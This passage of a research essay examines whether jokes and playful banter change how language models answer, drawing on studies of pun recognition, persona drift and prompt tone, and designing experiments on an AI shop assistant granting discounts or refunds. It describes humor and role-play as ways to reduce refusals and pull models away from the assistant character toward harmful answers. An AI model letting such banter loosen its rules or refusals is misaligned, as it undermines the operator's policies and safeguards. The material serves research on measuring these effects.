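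The analogy is loose because Ford and Ferguson's prejudiced listeners care what other people will tolerate and learn it partly from whether anyone objects to the joke, while the model in the sock shop has no audience except the customer. The model's own earlier replies might serve as a substitute for other people's reactions. If those replies treated robbing the shop as funny, the conversation contains no sign that anyone objects.

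### Three ways to answer a pirate

These theories predict different responses to the customer who demands a tenth of the booty. The model might treat the message as a game with no real request in it, and play along without giving a discount. It might treat the request as real but the stakes as lower, and give the discount. Or it might fail to recognize the joke and respond to the literal words.

| How the model reads the message | Likely answer | Real discount | If the customer adds "I'm serious" |
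|---|---|---|---|
| A game | "Aye, the booty be yours!", but no discount code | Less likely | More discounts |
| A real request with little at stake | A pirate joke and a working code | More likely | Fewer discounts |
| Literal | A note that the shop stocks no booty, or a warning about threats | Less likely | Little change, or a firmer refusal |

The last column gives a way to tell the readings apart. If the model dismissed the request as a game, a sign that the user is serious should make the model consider it. The same sign should make the model apply the rule again if the game had made the rule seem unimportant. A researcher would also have to add "I'm serious" to a plain request for ten percent off, because those words might change the model's answer even without a joke.

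An experimenter who looked for friendly or affirmative answers would count "Aye, the booty be yours!" as a success for the customer, even though it contains no code the customer could use at checkout. The safest measure is whether the model issued a working code or, in experiments on refusals, whether the answer contains anything that someone could use.

Different models could follow different rows, and so could the same model with different requests, so the effects could cancel out in an average.

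### Do models get the joke?

A model can joke back, or treat a joking request as low-stakes, only if it recognizes the joke. If it doesn't, it is more likely to take the message literally. So the response we should expect depends partly on how well models understand humor.

*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on memes, cartoons and comics, distinguishes between a model's ability to recognize a joke and its ability to understand it. A model can correctly label a cartoon as humorous by relying on familiar surface patterns, without being able to explain what makes it funny. The survey covers humor in images, but the distinction applies equally to typed puns.

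In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) tested language models on broken puns. They took sentences such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on", and replaced the punning word with something that ruined the joke, such as "wyvern", "prolong" or "brag gone". GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, recognized that there was no pun in only 33% of the sentences with a similar-sounding replacement. Its best result for any type of replacement was 59%. The models didn't see puns everywhere, since they were right about at least 80% of random sentences.

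The models also relied on stock openings. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" contains a pun, which disappears if "a joke" is replaced with "chaotic". In a test with equal numbers of real puns and imitations like this one, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 identified 98% of the puns, but its other scores imply that it also labeled roughly four out of ten imitations as puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that sycophancy is partly responsible, because a model that tends to agree may read a pun into a sentence when someone asks about one.

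These models are well behind the current ones, but this kind of error makes it more plausible that a weak joke could influence a model as much as a funny one. A researcher could test this by comparing requests that contain real puns with requests that contain broken ones.

Puns are the easy case because most of what a reader needs to understand them is in the sentence. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) had eight models, some of them reasoning models, explain 600 jokes of different types, including puns and jokes that depend on news or pop culture. According to the research summary in *Harm or Humor* (2026), models' ability to explain jokes without first seeing examples is still unstable, and small changes in wording can break their apparent understanding. The summary adds that models misjudge which jokes are appropriate at work, especially when the offense is only implied.

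Newer models still had trouble with playful remarks in real conversations. *You Really Didn't Get That?* (Hong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) turned indirect and playful comments from four Chinese social media platforms into 4,735 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the earlier conversation and offered five interpretations, most of them plausible misreadings. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged 68.7% correct, not counting questions they had written themselves, and the best scored 81.4%. People scored 90.8% on a random sample of the questions.

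Some of that gap may come from the questions. Models wrote the first drafts, and GPT-5.5 scored 97% on its own questions but only 63% on other models' questions. On the 343 questions that human reviewers had revised, people scored only 64%. The models scored between 30% and 40% on those same questions, so ambiguous questions don't explain the whole gap.

When the researchers showed the models only the comment, the question and the options, without the earlier conversation, the average score fell to 29.6%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing. An assistant that can see ten messages of pirate talk is therefore much more likely to understand "a tenth of the booty" than one that sees the phrase alone.

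Models often identified a comment as playful but misjudged its purpose. One advertisement for immigrating to the United States on a religious visa kept stressing the need for money, and someone commented, "My Buddha ferries only the wealthy across". A GPT model interpreted this as a strong moral criticism of the advertisement. Hong and colleagues think the commenter was mostly amused at how oddly religion, immigration and money fitted together.

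A model that takes a light remark too seriously could treat a joking threat as real and refuse a harmless request. A model that sees puns where there are none could take an earnest request as a game. Models also commonly misread cynical or prejudiced jokes as kinder than the writer meant, so they might take a rude demand for a discount as friendly banter.

Missing a joke entirely seems to be the least common problem for models of this kind, at least when the joke is as obvious as a customer demanding booty. They are more likely to take dry humor literally, though a person might also ask whether a customer using it was joking.

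### Playful talk and the assistant character

A playful conversation might also make a model follow its rules less strictly by moving it away from its usual character, the assistant. Even after post-training, a model can play many other characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to measure how far a model has moved from the assistant toward another character.

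They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions as themselves and as 275 other characters. From the models' internal activity, they calculated a direction:

*Assistant Axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity while fully playing other characters*

A later answer's position along this direction shows how much the model is behaving like its usual self. Strengthening the direction made models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

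Several of the characters and traits least similar to the assistant are playful. For Qwen, the five least similar characters included a pirate and a comedian, and the five least similar traits included "flippant", "irreverent" and "goofy". For Llama, the same lists included a fool among the characters and "sarcastic" among the traits. Long banter could therefore plausibly move a model away from the assistant, especially if the model joins in.

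Lu and colleagues used AI models to play the users in conversations of up to 15 turns about four subjects, which were coding, writing, emotional problems and the philosophy of AI. Models mostly stayed close to the assistant persona while helping with code or writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat when users asked for particular creative voices. Models moved away from the persona when users described emotional difficulties or pressed them about their own nature. The study did not test playful talk separately. One sample topic had the simulated user feel playful while speculating about how AI might categorize reality, but any drift in that conversation could be due to the philosophical subject instead of the playfulness.

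Models do seem more likely to answer harmful requests after moving away from the assistant character. In another experiment, researchers asked a model to play a character and answer a harmless question, then asked it a harmful one. The further its first answer was from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful second answer (correlations of .39 to .52). The type of character also mattered, since a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though the two were about equally far from the assistant. A jolly pirate who sells socks might be far from the assistant and still follow the owner's rules.

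A model can also return quickly to its assistant persona. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in how close the next answer was to that persona. In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a criminal who sold inside information, then drifted back toward the assistant as the user asked for ordinary explanations. It had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but when the user later asked about getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the repeated runs.

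This suggests that the wording of the request may matter more than the length of the banter. After ten messages about pirates, "Could I have ten percent off?" is still an ordinary question for a shop assistant and should make the model resume much of its usual behavior in that role, whereas "Hand over a tenth of the booty" keeps it in character as a pirate. A fair experiment would test both wordings after the same banter and after an equally long, ordinary conversation about sock sizes.

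Researchers could also test the mechanism with a method from the same paper. Lu and colleagues kept a model's internal activity from moving too far from its usual pattern as an assistant, which cut harmful answers to character-based prompts by nearly 60% without making the model less capable on their tests. The same limit should remove banter's advantage if banter wins discounts by pulling the model out of its assistant character, but it might make little difference if banter works through friendliness. The three models they studied were not among the most advanced and none used step-by-step reasoning, so newer assistants might be harder to pull out of character.

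### A claim and a request in the same joke

Findings about play may well carry over to language models, because play is easy to see in writing. Novels, scripts and forums are full of mock threats, silly voices and playful replies to them, and writers sometimes add "just kidding". A model trained on such text has probably learned how people signal play and how others respond.

A language model's training text also includes play that ends in different ways, such as one story where someone gets a free drink and another where someone points to the price list. The human experiments don't show which response a model should favor, partly because they measured different things. Nabi and colleagues and Schiro studied persuasive messages, and found that humor gave people a reason to take them less seriously. Ford and colleagues studied what people allowed themselves to do, which humor expanded for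 some of them.

Both effects could occur in one conversation. Suppose the shop lets its assistant decide whether to give regular customers ten percent off, and someone asks for the discount while joking about being a regular. With invented numbers, say the assistant accepts the claim from 80% of serious customers and grants the discount to 30% of those, so 24% of serious customers get it. When customers joke, it accepts the claim from only 50% but grants the discount to 48% of those, so 24% get it again. An experimenter who counted only the discounts would find no effect of humor, although joking made the assistant less likely to accept the claim and more likely to grant the discount once it had.

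## Separating humor from tone, novelty and warmth

Suppose an experimenter finds that a shop's assistant gives more discounts to customers who demand a tenth of the booty than to customers who ask "Could I have ten percent off?" The demand is a joke, but it is also more casual, odder, longer and perhaps friendlier than the plain question. Any of these differences could have caused the extra discounts.

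Recent studies of ordinary prompts show how much such differences in wording can affect a model's answers. Most of these studies measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so they aren't evidence that a joke would make a model agree or comply with a request.

### Length and politeness

Adding a joke makes the input longer, which can itself hurt performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models fell by 13.9% to 85% as their input grew, even when they could find all the relevant information and nothing distracted them. A one-line pun is far too short to have an effect like that, but a very long stretch of banter might.

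Researchers have tested politeness more than any other part of tone. In *Mind Your Tone*, Dobariya and Kumar (2025) put polite or rude openings before 50 questions and gave them to GPT-4o. It answered 80.8% correctly after very polite openings and 84.8% after very rude ones, such as "Hey gofer, figure this out," a difference of two questions out of 50. The neutral version had no opening, so it was also shorter. The significance tests compared ten runs of the same 50 questions, so they can show that the result is repeatable on those questions but not that rudeness helps on others.

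Dobariya and Kumar (2026), in a second paper called *Mind Your Tone*, reran the 50 questions and no longer found the pattern. GPT-4o scored 82.2% after very polite openings and 82.6% after very rude ones. They also tried seven tones, from flattery to threats, on 570 questions from a standard test of academic knowledge. Two of the four models seemed very sensitive to tone.

The openings again differed in length, and the neutral version had no opening. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) then tested the same models with openings of 18 to 25 words in every tone, including neutral. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst tone.

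| Model | Accuracy gap, unmatched openings | Accuracy gap, matched openings | Gap in answer length, matched openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 points | 1.2 points | 23% |
| GPT-5 nano | 11.1 points | 0.8 points | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 12.5 points | 3.0 points | 44% |

The two large gaps nearly disappeared. Matching the length may be part of the reason, but the later experiment also used new openings and instructions to reason step by step.

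The remaining differences in answer length may have little to do with tone, since the models may simply have been following the instructions in each opening. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite wrote its longest answers after the polite opening, which asked it to evaluate the question "carefully", and its shortest after the neutral one, which asked for a single letter. GPT-4o wrote its shortest answers after the rude opening, which told it not to "give any extra text". A joke can contain an instruction too. A customer who says "Take your time, my socks aren't going anywhere" is also telling the assistant not to hurry.

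The effects of politeness were also inconsistent in other studies. Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, tested three models on 1,446 questions in six subjects, ten times in each tone, and compared results for the same question across tones. Rudeness significantly lowered accuracy only for the GPT and Llama models in some humanities subjects. Most of the effects lost significance when the researchers combined subjects.

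In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) scored 22,500 responses from five models for qualities such as clarity and depth. Polite prompts improved average quality by up to 11%, but the best style depended on the language. English prompts worked best when courteous or direct, Hindi prompts when deferential, and Spanish prompts when assertive. Translating a set of jokes may therefore change the effect of their tone as well as their humor.

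### Casual and odd remarks

People rarely joke in formal language, and casual wording alone may influence a model. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) had eight models answer multiple-choice questions, then challenged them with a different answer. The table shows how often the models switched to it.

| Challenge | Style | Switched |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer, with a request to consider it | Formal | 24.1% |
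| The new answer with full reasoning | Formal | 56.1% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | Casual | 53.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | Casual | 84.5% |

A short casual remark swayed the models more than a full argument did. But the two casual remarks differed in effect by about 31 points, and the more effective one was also more confident. The formal challenges also told the model to take its "prior analysis into account", a reminder that the casual remarks lacked. Casualness may therefore explain only part of the difference. Similarly, a test of humor needs to compare each joke with a non-humorous remark that sounds equally confident.

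Casual wording can also change how much information a message conveys. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when the style of a patient's description changed. But some of the rewording may have hidden or played down clinical details, so a changed recommendation isn't necessarily a reaction to style. An experimenter who turns a complaint into a joke should check that the joke still conveys the whole complaint.

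Oddness is harder to separate from humor, because most jokes contain a surprise. Psychologists have studied it in people as the pique technique, in which someone asks for an unusual amount of money. In the original field study, strangers were more likely to give after an unusual request than after an ordinary one, and more of them asked what the money was for (11% versus 1%). The idea is that an odd request interrupts people's habit of refusing. But in three studies reported in *Replicating the Pique Technique of Compliance-Gaining* (Feeley, Dietrich and Musone, 2014), asking for $3.17 for a good cause worked no better than asking for $3.00. Oddness may therefore have only a weak effect on people, but its effect on models could differ.

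An odd remark is often also irrelevant, and irrelevant text can cause a model to make mistakes. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that a small Qwen reasoning model gave much more attention to useless details in simple arithmetic problems when it got the answer wrong than when it got the answer right. Either a joke or a serious remark about a broom could affect a model's handling of a refund request in the same way.

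### When friendliness is part of the joke

A friendly chat can make people more likely to comply, even without jokes. In *Dialogue Involvement as a Social Influence Technique*, Rudak, Nawrat and Dolinski report a series of field studies in which people were more likely to grant a request after a casual dialogue than after a monologue. A joke that gets a reply also starts a dialogue, though in Jordan's models an extra exchange reduced compliance.

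A joke may also reveal the user's mood, and mentioning a mood was enough to soften models' judgments in the experiments by Li and colleagues.

Sometimes a joking prompt is friendly for reasons unrelated to the joke. If it begins "Hi there, lovely people" and the control doesn't, the experimenter should remove the greeting. But a joke can itself make someone seem friendly, and this may be how it works. If so, an experimenter who matched the two prompts perfectly for friendliness would remove the effect and conclude that humor does nothing. Adding a prompt with a warm remark but no joke is more informative, because it tests whether the remark works as well as the joke.

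### Why too much humor may stop working

The one direct finding on humor and refusals comes from *Using Humor to Bypass Safety Guardrails in Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025). A humorous setting reduced refusals in several models, and using either less or more humor weakened the effect.

This resembles the inverted U in people, but the cause may be different. In the human theory, humor works by distracting people from their objections. Cisneros-Velarde suggests that too much humor stops working on a model because it distracts the model from the request.

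An inverted U can appear whenever humor has one effect that helps and another that hurts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that as a message gets funnier, an AI shop assistant's chance of granting a discount request it notices rises from 30% to 60% to 90%, while its chance of noticing the request falls from 100% to 80% to 30%. Customers would then get the discount 30%, 48% and 27% of the time. The final drop occurs because the assistant more often replies to the jokes and misses the request, even though it has become more willing to give the discount.

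Researchers can detect this by counting ignored requests separately from refusals. If ignored requests account for the fall, the model has lost track of the question. If refusals account for it, the extra humor may have led the model to treat the request as suspicious or apply a stricter standard.

### Five remarks and two harmless tasks

A fair test of humor could use two harmless tasks. In one, the model reads strong or weak arguments for banning cars from a campus, then rates the proposal from 1 to 7. A strong argument might be that injuries halved at similar universities after a ban. A weak one might be that a lecturer's nephew once visited a car-free campus and found it modern.

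In the other task, the model runs a simulated shop that allows refunds for 30 days, and a customer asks for one after 45 days. The researcher records whether the model issues the refund, refuses it or ignores the request.

Each message begins with one of five remarks, all 14 words long:

| Remark | Campus policy | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Related joke | I've spent so long looking for parking that it now counts as my major. | These socks have more holes than my excuse for bringing them back so late. |
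| Unrelated joke | My broom was late again this morning, and it says that it simply overswept. | The same |
| Odd remark | My broom was late again this morning, and it says that it simply overslept. | The same |
| Warm remark | Thank you for taking the time to help me, and I hope you're well. | The same |
| Neutral remark | I've spent so long looking for parking that I was late for my lecture. | These socks have several holes, and I know that I'm bringing them back late. |

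The neutral remarks make roughly the same complaint as the related jokes, so that the jokes don't also give the model a fact the neutral remarks leave out, such as that the socks have holes. The odd remark differs from the unrelated joke by one letter, which removes the pun but keeps the talking broom.

Researchers have already made similar pairs for other purposes. *One Joke to Rule them All?* (2025) gave GPT-4-Turbo examples of how to spoil a joke, such as changing "unbearable" to "intolerable" in a pun about a grizzly. Zangari and Marcuzzo had a model write puns and rephrased versions that kept a similar meaning without the wordplay.

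People should rate all the remarks for funniness, oddness and warmth before the experiment, since some readers will find a remark funny even if it was only meant to be odd, such as one about a broom that overslept. Models may be poor substitutes for these raters. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, two models without special training could tell funny texts from unfunny ones only 40% to 56% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing.

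The possible causes of a changed answer predict different patterns. The table compares each remark with the neutral one.

| Cause | Remarks with an effect | Rating of the car ban | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | None | No change | No change |
| Oddness | Odd remark and unrelated joke, about equally | No clear prediction | More, if surprise interrupts a routine refusal |
| Distraction | Both jokes and perhaps the odd remark | Rises with weak arguments, falls with strong ones | More if the model loses track of the rule, fewer if it loses track of the request |
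| Warmth | Warm remark, and jokes that seem friendly | Rises about equally with weak and strong arguments | More |
| Amusement | Both jokes, especially the funnier one | Rises with weak arguments, little change with strong ones | More, if the customer's reason is poor |
| Message discounting | Both jokes, especially the related one | Moves toward the model's rating without any arguments | Fewer |
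| Relaxed rules | Both jokes | No change | More |

The comparison between "overswept" and "overslept" is the most useful for testing the effect of humor itself. If both remarks raise refunds from 19% to 26%, the pun adds nothing, though a researcher who tested only the joke would have credited the humor. If only the related joke works, its relevance or the point it makes about the socks matters more than its humor.

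Two more conditions would help. A message with no opening remark would show whether adding any remark at all changes the answer, which comparing the five remarks can't show because they are the same length. A rating of the car ban without any arguments would provide the baseline needed to detect message discounting. Even then, a joke that made the model both friendlier and more distracted could produce the same ratings as amusement, so comparisons with the warm and odd remarks would be needed to tell these explanations apart.

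### How many trials the experiment needs

A rise from 19% to 26% is a reasonable target for the refund task because praise had that effect in the experiment on seven persuasion techniques. The usual formula for comparing two rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, is:

*trials per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With these rates:

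*7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.1924) / 0.07² ≈ 554*

The experiment therefore needs about 550 independent trials per condition, or about 2,750 for all five remarks. If the researcher compares one joke with each of the other four remarks and corrects for the four comparisons, the number rises to about 790 per condition.

Distinguishing the effect of a joke from that of a warm remark could be much harder. If the joke gets refunds 26% of the time and the warm remark 24%, the researcher would need about 7,300 trials of each to detect the difference. A smaller experiment might show that the joke gets more refunds than the neutral remark, but not whether its humor or its friendliness was responsible.

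### Many jokes instead of many runs

The 550 trials should use many different jokes, because repeated runs of the broom joke would reveal little about any other joke. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the same point about test questions, noting that repeated answers to one question are not independent draws. Repetition reduces the randomness in the model's answers but not the uncertainty from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, and repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance.

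In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) put either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question" before 198 difficult science questions, and ran each version 100 times. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 61 percentage points between the two wordings on one question, and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another. Across all the questions, the difference was not significant. A researcher who had tested only one of those two questions would have found a large and highly significant effect of politeness.

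Jokes could vary in the same way. Here, an item is a joke with its matched control and its own refund case. Suppose that jokes raise refunds by 7 points on average, but the true effect varies between items with a standard deviation of 15 points. Suppose also that the randomness in one pair of runs has a variance of 0.30. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the estimated average, is then:

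*standard error = √[(0.15² + 0.30 / runs per item) / number of items]*

| Items | Runs of each version per item | Total runs of each version | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 | 550 | 15.2 points |
| 10 | 55 | 550 | 5.3 points |
| 55 | 10 | 550 | 3.1 points |
| 550 | 1 | 550 | 2.4 points |

An 80% chance of detecting a 7-point rise requires a standard error of about 2.5 points. Of these four designs, only the one with 550 different items achieves that. With fewer than 36 items, even an unlimited number of runs would not be enough. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* describes the same limit in human experiments, where adding participants can't make up for having too few stimuli. Its example is early research on "risky shift", the idea that groups take more risks than individuals. Almost all of it used a single set of stimuli, which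 later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Repeated runs still help when good items are scarce. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that randomness in their answers usually caused more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers could therefore make small differences much easier to detect. Wang compared different models rather than different prompts, so the balance may differ for jokes. With the invented numbers above, running each version 20 times on 60 items would reach the required 2.5 points. That takes 1,200 runs of each version instead of 550, but a researcher has to write only 60 jokes.

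Variety also helps show that humor caused the effect. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, warn that using too few stimuli can make it unclear what an experiment varied. If every joke is about a broom, for example, the subject might have caused the effect instead of the humor. Varying the subject, the type of joke and the product makes such confounds less likely, though it can't separate humor from friendliness if all the jokes are unusually friendly.

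*Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* recommends a systematic procedure for choosing stimuli and warns that averaging results across stimuli can hide confounds. For the refund experiment, a chart with one point per joke would show whether most jokes helped a little or a few helped a lot. If the few that helped a lot all mentioned holes in the socks, the next experiment should test messages that mention the holes without joking.
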